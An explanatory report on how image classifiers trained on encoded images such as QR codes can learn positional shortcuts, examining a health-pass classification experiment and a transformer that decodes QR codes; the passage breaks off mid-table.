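# Positional shortcuts in encoded data: how image classifiers read a fixed place instead of learning the task

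## What is a positional shortcut in encoded data?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers work on photographs, but researchers also train them on encoded images, whose pixels represent the bits or bytes of a message rather than a visible object. Examples include QR codes and network packets drawn as grids of grey pixels, one pixel per byte. Researchers have built such classifiers to sort network traffic, flag QR codes that lead to fraudulent websites and tell valid health certificates from invalid ones.

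A message usually consists of several fields, each a single piece of information such as a name, a date or a word that marks a document as valid. The layout, meaning the order and lengths of the fields, determines where each field appears in the image. If the layout never changes, the same pixels always carry the same kind of information. A classifier can then use a positional shortcut, scoring well by checking a few of those pixels without learning to find or decode what its designers wanted it to read. The shortcut causes no visible problems until somebody adds a header, swaps two fields or enters a longer name that shifts everything after it.

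### Three kinds of network

A neural classifier computes its answer from the pixel values through layers of arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. During training, an algorithm uses labelled examples to adjust the weights in small steps so that the right labels get higher scores. The designers choose the examples and the architecture but don't write the rule that the classifier learns, and their choices leave many rules possible.

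In a fully connected network, every unit has a separate weight for each output of the layer before it. The first layer therefore has its own weights for each pixel and treats the picture as a list of numbers. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that if we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way and retrain, a fully connected network reaches the same accuracy, although the pictures now look like static. The network's design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, or that a shape in one corner is the same shape in another.

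A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image, applying the same weights at every place. If a pattern moves, the filter's response moves with it. This takes far fewer weights than a fully connected layer. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a layer with eight inputs and eight outputs needs 64 separate weights when fully connected, but only three shared weights when each output depends on an input and its two neighbours. To label the whole image, the network must combine the responses from all places. Taking their average or maximum discards the pattern's location, but other ways of combining them can keep it.

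The vision transformer is the newest of the three designs. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into patches and fed the sequence to a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with excellent results on standard image benchmarks. A transformer relates every patch to every other through an operation called attention. Attention alone ignores order, so the network first adds to each patch a set of learned numbers that represent its position (Dive into Deep Learning, *Transformers for Vision*).

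### Three rules for one string

In the string "invalide/Jeanne/Morel/1974", the first field is the class word, which gives the label. In the other class, this word is "approuvé" (approved). Suppose an image shows each bit of the string as one black or white pixel, in reading order, with eight bits per character. In the usual character codes, "i" is 01101001 and "a" is 01100001. These differ only in the fifth bit, so the fifth pixel of the image is enough to determine the label.

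A classifier can label every string in this format correctly by checking this one pixel. It can also do so by searching the whole image for the bit pattern of either class word, or by decoding the entire string and looking up the field it needs. Nothing in the training data favours one of these methods over the others.

If the class word comes last instead, as in "Jeanne/Morel/1974/invalide", searching and decoding still work, but the fifth pixel now belongs to the first letter of the holder's first name. In the same character codes, the capitals H to O and X to Z have a 1 in that place and the other capitals have a 0. The fixed-pixel rule would therefore reject Jeanne and Zoé and approve Anne and Pierre, regardless of the class word on their passes, and would be right about Jeanne only by coincidence.

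A program that decodes the whole string does more than the task requires, since it could also report the year of birth. Decoding is still a realistic goal for a network. The transformer in *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* (2025) takes the bits of a QR code as input and outputs the complete text.

### Why a matching test set cannot tell them apart

Developers usually test a classifier by splitting one body of data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Statisticians describe the two parts as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The test catches overfitting, where a rule fits the training examples so closely that it fails on new ones of the same kind. But a random split leaves the same regularities in both parts. If the class word comes first in all the strings, it comes first in the test strings too, and the fixed-pixel rule gets a perfect score.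 Collecting more data from the same source does not fix this.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, arranged these possibilities as nested sets. Only some of the rules a network could implement fit the training data, and only some of those also succeed on an i.i.d. test set. This smaller group contains both the solution the designers intended and the shortcuts. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when an incidental regularity of that data changes. Distinguishing it from the intended solution requires test data that differ systematically from the training data. For encoded images, the natural choice is a shifted-layout test, in which the field moves but the content and label stay the same.

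Shortcuts are also common outside encoded data. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital from signs such as a metal token on the scan, and because pneumonia was more frequent in some hospitals than in others, it could guess the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital alone. Older literature calls the same fault by names such as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) brings several of these lines of research together under the heading of shortcut learning.

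Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers want the classifier to do, including which changes of layout it should handle. If every pass put the class word first, and no one planned to change that, checking the fifth pixel would be a good way to read a pass. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Researchers are still working on a firmer definition of a shortcut, but they lack a unified formal one, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). For encoded data, designers therefore have to state which changes of layout matter before anyone can say that a classifier has failed.

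In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) examined nine models from eight published papers on computer networks. All had nearly perfect scores on i.i.d. test data, which is drawn from the same distribution as the training data. They judged none of the models credible, a term they use for a model that works in new settings and whose decisions people understand. They selected the models informally and criticized other faults besides shortcuts, so their result doesn't show how common positional shortcuts are. Removing suspicious fields in advance is only a partial safeguard. According to *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), many studies of network traffic delete obvious identifiers, such as the sender's and receiver's addresses, but less obvious giveaways often remain in the data unnoticed.

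### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated a simple positional shortcut with a toy experiment. They made 4,000 training images, half stars and half moons, each showing a single shape on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the canvas, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A person would sort these images by shape, but the location also identifies the label, and so does the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

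The team trained a small fully connected network, with three layers of 1,024 units each, for five passes through the images. It classified the training images with 100% accuracy and also did well on new images with the same arrangement. The researchers then made 2,000 more images, again half stars and half moons, but placed the shapes anywhere on the canvas. Accuracy dropped to 51.0%. Guessing on 2,000 images would typically score within about one percentage point of 50%, so the network had learned nothing useful about the shapes themselves.

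A fully connected network can learn such a rule with a single unit. The unit gives every pixel in the two "star" quarters a weight of plus one and every other pixel a weight of minus one, then adds up the weights of the white pixels. The sum is positive for every star in the training set and negative for every moon. Once the shapes can appear anywhere, a star lands mostly in the "moon" quarters about half the time, and the rule does no better than chance.

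*Shortcuts*, a 2020 article by three members of the team in the online magazine The Gradient, concludes that location and shape were both valid solutions to the problem defined by the training data. The people who looked at the pictures preferred shape, but nothing in the training data indicated that preference.

For comparison, the team trained a convolutional network on the same images. It had three convolutional layers and then averaged each filter's responses over the whole canvas before choosing a label. It scored 100% on both the training images and the images with random positions, so it was not relying on location. This does not establish that it had learned shape, because a rule that counts white pixels would also work at any position. Excluding that rule would require a test with shapes of varying size, which Geirhos and colleagues suggest for this purpose.

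They also remark in a footnote that a convolutional network would be "prevented from taking this shortcut by design". This is fair for the network they trained, since its averaging step removes nearly all trace of where a response came from. It goes too far as a claim about convolutional networks in general, and elsewhere in the paper they say only that convolutions make it harder for a model to use location.

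### Three forms of the evidence

The stars and moons are a clear case because the location of the shape was sufficient by itself. Experiments on encoded data are often less clear, and "the network relies on position" can mean different things in different studies. This report distinguishes three forms to organize the evidence, but they are not an established classification.

A position-only cue is a cue whose location alone reveals the label. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) built one by adding the same 4×4-pixel white patch to every training image, in a different place for each class. The quarters of the canvas in the stars-and-moons experiment worked the same way.

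In fixed-place reading, the network reads the right content, but only at the place where it sat during training. The fifth-pixel rule is an example, since that pixel belongs to the class word until the layout changes. *Apprentissage profond pour la classification de QR Codes bruités* (Leygonie, Lobry and Wendling, 2023) reports a result that fits this pattern. Its network classified imitation health passes better when the class word was at the start of the string than when it came after names of varying length.

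In a layout mismatch, the layout differs between classes, so the same pixel holds different fields in different classes. In one public collection of network recordings, for example, ordinary traffic has a header containing hardware addresses, but about nine in ten samples sent through a VPN (an encrypted tunnel) lack this header, so the same byte can hold part of a hardware address in one class and the number of a transmission protocol in the other.

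The forms differ in how much of the task the network has learned. In fixed-place reading, it has at least found the relevant field, and the classifier may work well as long as the format does not change. With a position-only cue or a layout mismatch, a network can score high without learning anything about the content. A dataset can also contain more than one form, and a drop in accuracy after a field moves is not enough to identify which one was responsible.

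## How does a character's place in a string fix its place in a QR code?

The picture in which the fifth pixel revealed the label was simplified to one pixel per bit, in reading order. A QR code is also a grid of black and white squares, called modules, where black stands for 1 and white for 0. But the encoder adds a header before the text and error-correction data after it, places the whole sequence in the grid in a zigzag, and then inverts the colour of some modules.

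These steps involve no chance, so the same string with the same settings always gives the same code. Leygonie and colleagues generated their imitation health passes with the Python library qrcode, and they conclude that a character with a fixed place in the string has a fixed place in the code. That is true as long as the code's size, error correction level and character encoding stay the same. The colour of the modules in that place can still change.

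### From a string to a row of bits

QR codes come in 40 sizes, called versions. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *QR code bar code symbology specification* (2024), sets version 1 at 21 modules a side and adds four modules a side with each version, up to 177. It also defines four levels of error correction, L, M, Q and H, which let a reader restore about 7, 15, 25 and 30% of the codewords (groups of eight bits). The examples below use version 3 at level L, which has 29 modules a side and room for 55 data codewords.

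A string with lower-case letters needs byte mode, because the more compact alphanumeric mode has no lower-case letters. Thonky's *Data Encoding*, part of an online tutorial on QR codes, gives the order of the bits. The first four bits give the mode, which is 0100 for byte mode. The next eight bits in versions 1 to 9, or 16 bits in larger versions, give the number of characters. The text follows, normally with one byte per character.

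The header in a small code is therefore 4 + 8 = 12 bits long. If we count characters and bits from 0, character i starts at bit 12 + 8i. The first letter fills bits 12 to 19, and the ninth starts at bit 76. From version 10 on, the formula becomes 20 + 8i. Both formulas assume that the encoder stays in one mode. According to the release notes on PyPI, the index of Python packages, the qrcode library can split a string into chunks and use the most efficient mode for each. Each chunk then has its own header, and later characters start at different bits than the formulas predict.

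After the text, the encoder adds a terminator of four zeros. A string of n characters then takes 12 + 8n + 4 bits, which is n + 2 codewords. The encoder fills any remaining space by alternating two fixed bytes, 11101100 and 00010001. The string "invalide/Jeanne/Morel/1974" has 26 characters, so it takes 28 codewords, and padding fills the other 27.

Next, the encoder computes the error-correction codewords, 15 in this case, using Reed-Solomon coding. Cox (2012) explains in *QArt Codes* that the message bits remain visible in the encoded sequence and the correction bytes follow them, so every bit of the original message has its own module. Leygonie and colleagues describe the coding as replicating the information at a distance, which would mean that a classifier could find the class word in more than one place, but the correction bytes are not a second copy of the message.

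Cox also notes that combining two encoded messages by XOR, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ, produces another correctly encoded message. So swapping one class word for another of the same length flips the same error-correction bits, whatever name is on the pass. But the values of those bits also depend on the name and the date, so no single bit reliably indicates the label.

### Seventeen bits that separate the words

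Suppose the class word comes first. The table compares the first seven letters of "approuvé" and "invalide" in ASCII, the basic character code for unaccented text.

| Letter pair | "approuvé" | "invalide" | Message bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / i | 01100001 | 01101001 | 16 |
| p / n | 01110000 | 01101110 | 23, 24, 25, 26 |
| p / v | 01110000 | 01110110 | 33, 34 |
| r / a | 01110010 | 01100001 | 39, 42, 43 |
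| o / l | 01101111 | 01101100 | 50, 51 |
| u / i | 01110101 | 01101001 | 55, 56, 57 |
| v / d | 01110110 | 01100100 | 63, 66 |

That makes 17 bits, any one of which determines the label. The eighth pair, "é" and "e", adds more such bits. Unaccented letters, digits and slashes all have codes that start with 0, but the code for "é" starts with 1 in both encodings that an encoder is likely to use, so bit 68, the first bit of the eighth character, also separates the words.

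A classifier that relies on several of these bits can tolerate damage to some of them, so it is more robust than one that uses the one-pixel rule. It still depends just as much on the layout, because all the bits move together when the word moves.

### Through the grid in a zigzag

Part of the grid carries no text. Three large squares in the corners, the finder patterns, help a scanner locate the code, and smaller alignment patterns and dotted timing lines help it work out the grid. Thonky's *Module Placement in Matrix* describes how the encoder fills the rest. It starts at the bottom right and works upwards in a band two modules wide, placing one bit on the right and the next on the left. At the top it moves to the next band on the left and works downwards, then up again, skipping any module already taken.

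In a version 3 code, rows and columns run from 0 to 28, starting at the top left. The first band has 20 free rows, so it holds bits 0 to 39. Bit k is in row 28 − ⌊k/2⌋, where ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down, and in column 28 if k is even or column 27 if k is odd. Bit 16, which differs between "a" and "i", is therefore in row 20, column 28. When the class word comes first, its eight one-byte characters occupy bits 12 to 75, all within the four rightmost columns.

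Now put the class word last and compare two holders:

- In "Anne/Roy/1974/invalide", the class word is at character 14 and starts at bit 124. The bit that separates "a" from "i" is number 128, in row 18, column 22.
- In "Guillemette/Charpentier/1974/invalide", the class word is at character 29 and starts at bit 244. The same bit of the word is now number 248, in row 28, column 15.

The longer name moves the class word by 15 characters, or 120 bits. On the grid, the module that reveals the class moves ten rows down and seven columns to the left. Its old place now holds a bit of the "a" in "Charpentier", which has the same code as the "a" in "approuvé". A classifier that had learned to check bit 128 from passes like Anne's would approve Guillemette's invalid pass because of a letter in her surname.

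The word's shape also depends on its position. On a straight stretch of the path, each letter takes up two columns and four rows, filled from the bottom in an upward band and from the top in a downward one. Alignment patterns and other obstacles change the shape further. On Anne's pass, the "i" of "invalide" ends just above an alignment pattern, and the "n" continues below it, five rows further down. The "v" turns upwards in the next band, where the first five bits of the "a" run past the pattern in a single column.

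This limits how much a convolutional network gains from sliding the same filter across the image. A photographed cat looks much the same if it moves to the left, but moving a word within a QR code can flip, split or stretch its pattern. A filter that detects one arrangement won't necessarily respond to another, so the network would need filters for several arrangements and a way to combine them.

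### How the mask changes the colours

After placing the bits, the encoder applies one of eight fixed mask patterns, which invert some modules to balance black and white and avoid shapes that might interfere with scanning. Nayuki's interactive demonstration, *Creating a QR Code step by step*, shows the encoder trying all eight and keeping the one with the fewest penalty points. The encoder adds points for long runs and two-by-two blocks of one colour, shapes that resemble the finder patterns, and an imbalance of black and white. Thonky's *Data Masking* notes that the score covers the whole grid, so a different name can lead to a different mask, which may change the colour of the class word's modules without moving them.

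Each mask is a simple formula. Pattern 1, for example, inverts every module in an even-numbered row, and pattern 2 inverts every module whose column number is divisible by three. Patterns 0, 1, 3, 6 and 7 invert the module in row 20, column 28, according to the formulas in Thonky's *Mask Patterns*, and patterns 2, 4 and 5 do not, so a white module there can mean "invalide" on one pass and "approuvé" on another.

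The accuracy of a one-module rule depends on how often each mask pattern occurs. In *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions*, 60.6% of a set of version 3 codes containing internet addresses used pattern 1, and 29.1% used pattern 4. The five patterns that invert our module made up about 68% of the set. If health passes had the same mix in both classes, a classifier that took a white module for "invalide" would be right about 68% of the time.

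A classifier could do better by comparing neighbouring modules. The module to the left, in column 27, carries bit 17, which is 0 in both "a" and "i". Mask patterns 1, 4 and 6 invert either both modules or neither, so the two have the same colour for "approuvé" and different colours for "invalide". Under the other five patterns, this comparison would always be wrong. With the mix of masks above, it would be right about 92% of the time, without the classifier having to identify the mask.

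The network could correct those cases too by using the mask number, which is in the code itself. The format information, a 15-bit string, records the error-correction level and the mask. The encoder puts two copies of it at fixed positions beside the finder patterns and doesn't mask them. Thonky's *Format Version Tables* lists all 32 possible strings. At level L, the string for mask pattern 1 begins with 111 and the string for mask pattern 4 begins with 110, so the third bit is enough to tell these two apart.

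If only patterns 1 and 4 occurred, the pass would be invalid whenever the modules for bit 16 and that third format bit had different colours. A single unit that adds up weighted pixels can't compute this rule, because the effect of one module depends on the other, but a network with a layer of non-linear units between the pixels and the output can. With all eight masks, the rule needs three format bits instead of one. Learning this is well within a neural network's ability, given that a transformer in *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* learned to identify the mask without error. Masking therefore makes fixed-place reading harder to learn, but it doesn't force a network to search for the word.

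### Versions, blocks and accents

Changing the version moves the class word even if it stays first in the string. In version 2, bit 16 is in row 16, column 24, and in version 3 it is in row 20, column 28. Both places are eight rows above the bottom right corner, so a network could still find the bit if the developers lined up the codes at that corner. Lining up the codes this way doesn't line up the whole word. Bit 39, the first that differs between "r" and "a", is 12 rows up and three columns in from the corner in version 2, but 19 rows up and one column in from it in version 3, because the taller grid has a longer first band.

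The string "invalide/Jeanne/Moreau/12/03/1974", with the date written in full, has 33 characters. It needs version 3 at levels L and M but version 4 at levels Q and H, where error correction takes up more space. Leygonie and colleagues used all four levels in their training data. Mixing levels can produce grids of different sizes from strings of the same length, unless the developers fix the version in advance.

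According to Thonky's *Structure Final Message*, small codes keep their data in one block, but in larger codes the encoder divides the codewords into several blocks and interleaves them. The encoder takes the first codeword of each block, then the second of each, and so on, which limits the damage a stain or tear does to any single block.

The 33-character string at level H is split into four blocks of nine data codewords each, so codewords that are consecutive in the text are mostly four places apart in the grid's sequence. The header is one and a half codewords long, so every letter straddles two codewords. But the final "e" of "invalide" also straddles the boundary between the first two blocks, which puts its first half in place 32 of the sequence and its second half in place 1, counting from 0.

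Interleaving follows fixed rules, so each bit still has a fixed place for a given version and level. But the layout could vary even if every pass were version 4, because the encoder would use one block at level L, two at M and Q, and four at H. The developers would also have to fix the level, or the network would have to learn a separate set of places for each arrangement.

The accent in "approuvé" can also move the text that follows it. According to Thonky's *Byte Mode Encoding*, the default character set for byte mode is ISO 8859-1, in which "é" takes one byte, but some readers also recognize UTF-8, in which it takes two. If the encoder uses UTF-8 and the class word comes first, the holder's name starts at bit 92 on approved passes and at bit 84 on invalid ones. All the later fields shift by the same eight bits, so the classes differ in layout as well as in the class word.

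It isn't clear whether this happened in the health-pass experiment. When Leygonie and colleagues tested a conventional decoder, they accepted "approuv" without the final letter, citing ASCII compatibility. The accent evidently caused a problem somewhere between encoding and decoding, but that doesn't show how many bytes the accented letter took.

### The length of the string is visible too

When the class word comes last, its place depends on the length of the string, which the code records at a fixed place. In a version 3 code, the eight-bit length count is in rows 23 to 26 of the two rightmost columns. Before masking, it is 00010110 for Anne's 22 characters and 00100101 for Guillemette's 37.

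The padding also gives this information. It starts at codeword 24 on Anne's pass and at codeword 39 on Guillemette's, so the modules in codewords 24 to 38 hold padding on Anne's pass and text on Guillemette's. Even one extra character swaps the two alternating bytes throughout the rest of the padding. These bytes differ in seven of their eight bits, so most of the modules there change value before masking.

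Length can also be a weak clue to the label. Besides "approuvé" and "invalide", Leygonie and colleagues tried the pairs "valide" and "invalide", and "true" and "false". If the name and date are the same, a pass with "invalide" is two characters longer than one with "valide", and a pass with "false" is one character longer than one with "true". Names vary in length by more than that, so the length count can't determine the label, but a network could use it to guess somewhat better than chance without reading the class word.

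The more important use of the string's length would be to locate the word. If "invalide" or a one-byte-per-letter "approuvé" ends a string of n characters, it always starts at bit 8n − 52. A network could learn a separate place for each common length and use the length count or the padding to choose among them. It would then classify passes correctly even though the word's position varies, without being able to search for the word in general. It would fail if a name made the string longer than any in its training data, or if someone added a field after the class word.

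## What did the health-pass experiment show?

Leygonie, Lobry and Wendling studied the limits of ordinary image classifiers on what they call abstract images, which show nothing a person could recognize. QR codes are a convenient example because conventional software can read them but people can't read them by eye. The team trained a network to sort imitation health passes into valid and invalid ones, damaged the codes in various ways, and compared the network with a standard decoder. The network outperformed the decoder, by a wide margin in two of the three tests. It also did better when the class word was always in the same place in the code, and the team concluded that abstract images need to keep their information in a fixed place.

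### Imitation passes and two ways to read them

Each pass in the experiment encoded a first name, a surname, a date of birth and a class word. The class word alone gave the label, so the task was much simpler than checking a real pass. According to Le Monde's *Math in your sanitary pass* (2021), the French pass recorded a vaccination, a test result or a recovery in a grid of 85 rows and 85 columns, or 7,225 modules. This is the size of a version 17 code. A string such as "Jeanne/Moreau/12/03/1974/invalide" fits in version 3 or 4, which have 841 and 1,089 modules.

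The training set had 15,840 images, covering all four error-correction levels and several kinds of noise. The network was ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer convolutional network. It averages each filter's responses over the whole image before the final classification step, like the convolutional network in the stars-and-moons experiment whose output didn't depend on location. Location can still affect ResNet18's output, because earlier layers can encode it in those responses.

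For comparison, the team used pyzbar, a Python interface to the open-source reader ZBar. It recovers the whole string, including the class word, which gives the label.

On test sets of 2,000 images, the network classified 99.5%, 99.35% and 99.35% correctly under three realistic kinds of noise, while the decoder scored 63.5%, 54.3% and 97.5%. The team also flipped pixels at random between black and white, and the decoder failed completely when 6% or more of the pixels were flipped.

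Leygonie and colleagues repeated the experiment with codes for Facebook and Twitter in place of the two kinds of pass. The new content may have been no harder to find. In ordinary web addresses, the site's name follows an opening such as "https://www.", which has the same length for both sites. If the codes contained such addresses, the "f" or "t" that begins the name was always in the same place, and the character codes for those two letters differ in two bits. The text after the name would also start one character later for Facebook, so the two classes would differ in layout.

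### Why the decoder lost

Part of the gap arises because a classifier always picks a class, while the decoder, pyzbar, sometimes gives no output. *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* explains that this happens when the damage exceeds a certain threshold. If all the decoder's failures were codes it couldn't read, guessing at random between the two classes for those codes would have raised its scores to about 82%, 77% and 99%. Where the decoder had scored 97.5%, the network's lead would have shrunk to about half a percentage point. At a checkpoint, no output can be better than a guess, since the holder can show the pass again.

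The decoder also had to straighten the code and work out which way up it was, using the finder patterns in the corners. The noise damaged these patterns too, so the decoder could fail before it read any bits, even if the class word was intact. The network didn't need the patterns because its images already showed the code in a known orientation.

*QR error correction helps and hinders scanning* (2021), which Leygonie and colleagues cite, describes a test of ZBar on 12,800 combinations of code and noise, covering all 40 versions and all four correction levels. The noise consisted of black and white blotches that imitated dirt and reflections. It left the finder patterns intact because the results were "catastrophically worse" otherwise. ZBar's success fell off above roughly 6% damage at level L, 12% at level M, 18% at level Q and 20% at level H. By comparison, a decoder that fails completely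 at 6% damage at every level looks weak.

Random flips do more harm than blotches of the same total area, which the finder patterns alone don't explain. Error correction repairs whole codewords, and a single wrong module spoils one. A blotch concentrates its errors in a few neighbouring codewords, so it spoils fewer of them than scattered flips do. If each module flips with probability p, the expected share of spoiled codewords is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. At p = 6%, this is 39%, well above the roughly 30% that level H can restore. The expected share reaches the limit of level L at about 0.9% flipped modules, and the limits of M, Q and H at about 2.0%, 3.5% and 4.4%.

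An experiment in *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* confirms that flips alone can make the decoder fail. The experiment left the finder patterns intact and flipped 20 bits elsewhere in version 3 codes at level L, about 3.4% of the roughly 600 eligible modules. Pyzbar returned nothing for the altered codes. On average, 20 flips corrupt about 17 of a code's 70 codewords, and its error correction can repair only seven.

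These calculations treat a flipped pixel as a flipped module. If each module covers many pixels, a reader that samples one pixel per module misreads just as many modules, but a reader that averages over each module misreads far fewer. Leygonie and colleagues don't report the size of their images, so we can't tell how much of the decoder's failure at 6% came from lost finder patterns and how much from corrupted codewords.

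Decoding is also harder because the decoder must reconstruct the entire string, including the name and date, while the network only has to choose between two classes. A classifier that knows the mask could take a majority vote among three fixed modules that separate the class words. If 6% of modules are flipped at random, the vote is wrong only when at least two of the three have flipped, which happens about 1% of the time. With five modules, the error rate drops to about 0.2%.

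A network could therefore reach high accuracy on noisy codes with a very simple rule. The accuracy suggests that the network combines evidence from several modules, but doesn't indicate that it can find the class word anywhere else. Leygonie and colleagues conclude that deep learning can be relevant for "understanding" abstract images. That word overstates the result, because a vote among five modules could match it, at least under random flips.

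### When the class word moved to the front

Leygonie and colleagues compared two positions for the class word. They first put the word at the end of the string and tried three pairs: "approuvé" and "invalide", "valide" and "invalide", and "true" and "false". They then moved the best-performing pair to the start of the string, and the network did better.

Their explanation is that the word's position had become constant, since names of varying length no longer came before it. They conclude more generally that the model performs very well on abstract images with a constant format, as long as the location of the information does not change.

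Choosing the best of three pairs doesn't undermine the comparison. The best of several results is often slightly lucky, so the pair's score at the end of the string was probably a little inflated, and the result improved despite that.

But "must" is too strong. The team trained and tested the network with the word last, then trained and tested it with the word first, but never trained a network on one arrangement and tested it on the other. The comparison therefore shows that a constant place makes the task easier to learn. It doesn't measure how far a trained network's accuracy falls when the word moves, which might be to chance or hardly at all.

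The improvement also doesn't show which rule the network learned. Suppose the training images were divided evenly among the four correction levels, with 3,960 at each level, and the names came in 20 equally common combined lengths. If the word came first, a network could learn the word's place at a given level from all 3,960 images. If it came last, it would appear in 20 different places, with only about 200 images for each. A network that reads fixed places would therefore do worse with the word last.

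A network that searched for the word would probably do worse too. The zigzag changes the word's shape as well as its location, so the network would have to learn many shapes, each from fewer examples. Fixed-place reading plausibly explains the result, especially since it is so simple when the word comes first, but a search that improves with more data would produce the same difference.

The team's explanation also does not separate two properties of the first field, that its position is constant and that it comes at the start. In a version 3 code, a class word at the start sits next to the edge, clear of the alignment pattern. A word at the end is more likely to run around that pattern, and its shape varies more. A simple control would keep the class word last but pad every name with spaces to a fixed length. If accuracy then rose as much as it did in the experiment, the constant position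 would be responsible. Otherwise, something about the start of the code would also be helping.

Leygonie and colleagues treat the need for a constant place as a constraint on their method rather than calling it a shortcut. This fits their aim of learning what kind of image suits the model. Someone who wanted a reader for passes from several issuers, each with its own order of fields, would have reason to see the same dependence as a fault.

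### Word lengths and image sizes

The differences between word pairs are harder to interpret than those between positions, because the pairs vary in several ways at once. The table gives the length of each word and the number of bits that differ within each pair, assuming one byte per letter. If one word is longer, the count leaves out its extra letters.

| Pair | Letters | Differing bits with the starts aligned | Differing bits with the ends aligned |
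|---|---|---|---|
| "approuvé" / "invalide" | 8 and 8 | 20 | 20 |
| "valide" / "invalide" | 6 and 8 | 16 | 0 |
| "true" / "false" | 4 and 5 | 11 | 9 |

When the class word comes last, it starts at the same place in any two strings whose holders' names have the same combined length. It ends at the same place in any two strings of the same total length.

The pair "valide" and "invalide" is the most awkward because "invalide" contains "valide". A network would find "valide" on every pass, whether it searched for the word or used the string's length to locate the last six letters. To tell the passes apart, it would have to check the two characters before those letters, which are "in" on an invalid pass and the end of the preceding field on a valid one. Any difference in accuracy between the pairs could therefore come from the number of useful bits, the length of the words or this overlap.

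Word length can also change the size of the code. With the class word last, Jeanne Moreau's string has 31 characters if the word is "valide" and 33 if it is "invalide". At level L, version 2 holds up to 32 characters. Unless the team fixed the version in advance, her valid pass would have 25 modules a side and her invalid one 29, so a network could tell them apart by grid size without using the class word. This would happen only for strings close to a version's limit, but names vary in length, so some strings would be.

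Image size can't easily explain why the same pair did better at the start. Moving a field doesn't change the length of the string, so the QR version stays the same. Image size does affect how constant the "constant" place was, because the training data mixed correction levels. The example web address in *QR error correction helps and hinders scanning* needs version 3 at level L and version 6 at level H. If both codes fill an image of the same size, each module at level H has half the area of one at level L.

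If Leygonie and colleagues scaled all their codes to one image size, the position and size of the class word at the start varied with the version and level. If they didn't, the word's distance from the top left corner of the image still varied with the version. Either way, the network handled a few layouts that it had seen in training. This is more flexible than the one-pixel rule, but much less flexible than a general ability to find the word.

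Scaling can also blur the modules. In *Image-Based Malware Classification Using QR and Aztec Codes* (2024), another team encoded features of harmful and harmless programs as QR codes and trained a convolutional network to classify them. The paper lists the codes as version 1, with five-pixel modules, a border one module wide and an image size of 395 by 395 pixels. Those dimensions imply 77 modules a side without the border, which is version 15, so the software presumably used a larger version to fit the data.

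The team then shrank the images to 128 by 128 pixels. At about 1.6 pixels per module, many pixels must have blended neighbouring modules. The network's accuracy was 82.7%, lower than that of three conventional methods, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shrinking, and the authors also saw signs of overfitting. The report on the health passes gives neither the image size nor the scaling method, so readers can't tell whether its network received clean modules or blurred ones.

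### From passes to medical histories

Leygonie and colleagues used the QR codes as a trial run for a different kind of abstract image. They want to classify people's medical histories from the Système national des données de santé (SNDS), the French national health database, for example to detect a disease. The database combines health insurance records, hospital data and causes of death in about 200 tables with more than 3,000 variables. Most tables have one row per medical event, so one person can have many rows.

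Conventional methods reduce the number of variables before training, which loses information. The team proposes instead to draw each person's history as a grid of pixels, where a pixel's position and colour represent a type of medical event. They illustrate this with images for the class "has been pregnant", where pixels represent events from pregnancy monitoring.

The designers of these images choose the layout, so they can give each type of event a permanent place. Reading fixed places would then be the intended task, and the condition the team drew from the QR experiment would become a rule for drawing the images. The rule would also apply to later updates, because a network trained on the old images might misread the new ones if someone inserted a new type of event and moved the others along.

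This is harder because Leygonie and colleagues also want the images to preserve the full timing of events. If each calendar month had its own column, the same prenatal examination would appear in different columns for different women, depending on when they were pregnant. In the QR experiment, results were poorer when the class word's position varied in a similar way because it followed names of different lengths. Counting months from the start of each pregnancy would line up the examinations, but the team would first have to know who had been pregnant and when, which is part of what the classifier is supposed to find out.

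## Can a network learn to decode the whole code instead?

The health-pass classifier only had to tell two words apart, so a few fixed modules could be enough. A network that outputs the entire text has to use much more of the code. In *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions*, Yoda, Kawamoto and Kera trained a transformer to do this with QR codes containing internet domain names. It returned more than 90% of the names with every character correct. But in each of the main experiments, all the codes had the same version, error-correction level and mask pattern, so every letter had a fixed place and fixed colours.

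### From modules to a domain name

The first half of the transformer takes in the modules as a list of zeros and ones, with a learned vector for each position. The second half outputs the text piece by piece, using what it has already produced.

The team drew domain names from Tranco, a public ranking of popular websites. For each combination of version, level and mask, they made 500,000 codes for training and 1,000 for testing. They counted an output as a success only if it matched the original name exactly.

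At level L, the average success rate over the eight masks was 98.3% for version 1, 94.8% for version 2 and 93.9% for version 3. A name counts as a success only if every character is right. If errors in different characters were independent, a 94% success rate on 20-character names would mean getting about 99.7% of characters right. Larger codes can hold longer names, which allow more chances for a mistake, and this may explain part of the decline. Many failures were near misses. For example, the network turned "dtv2009.gov" into "dtv2008.gov", and the character codes for 9 and 8 differ by one bit.

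### One mask at a time

In practice, the encoder chooses the mask for each code, so the team also trained a network on version 3 codes with automatically chosen masks. They tested it on 1,000 codes for each pattern, and its average success rate was only 68.3%.

| Mask pattern | Share of training codes | Approximate number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 6,500 | 59.6% |
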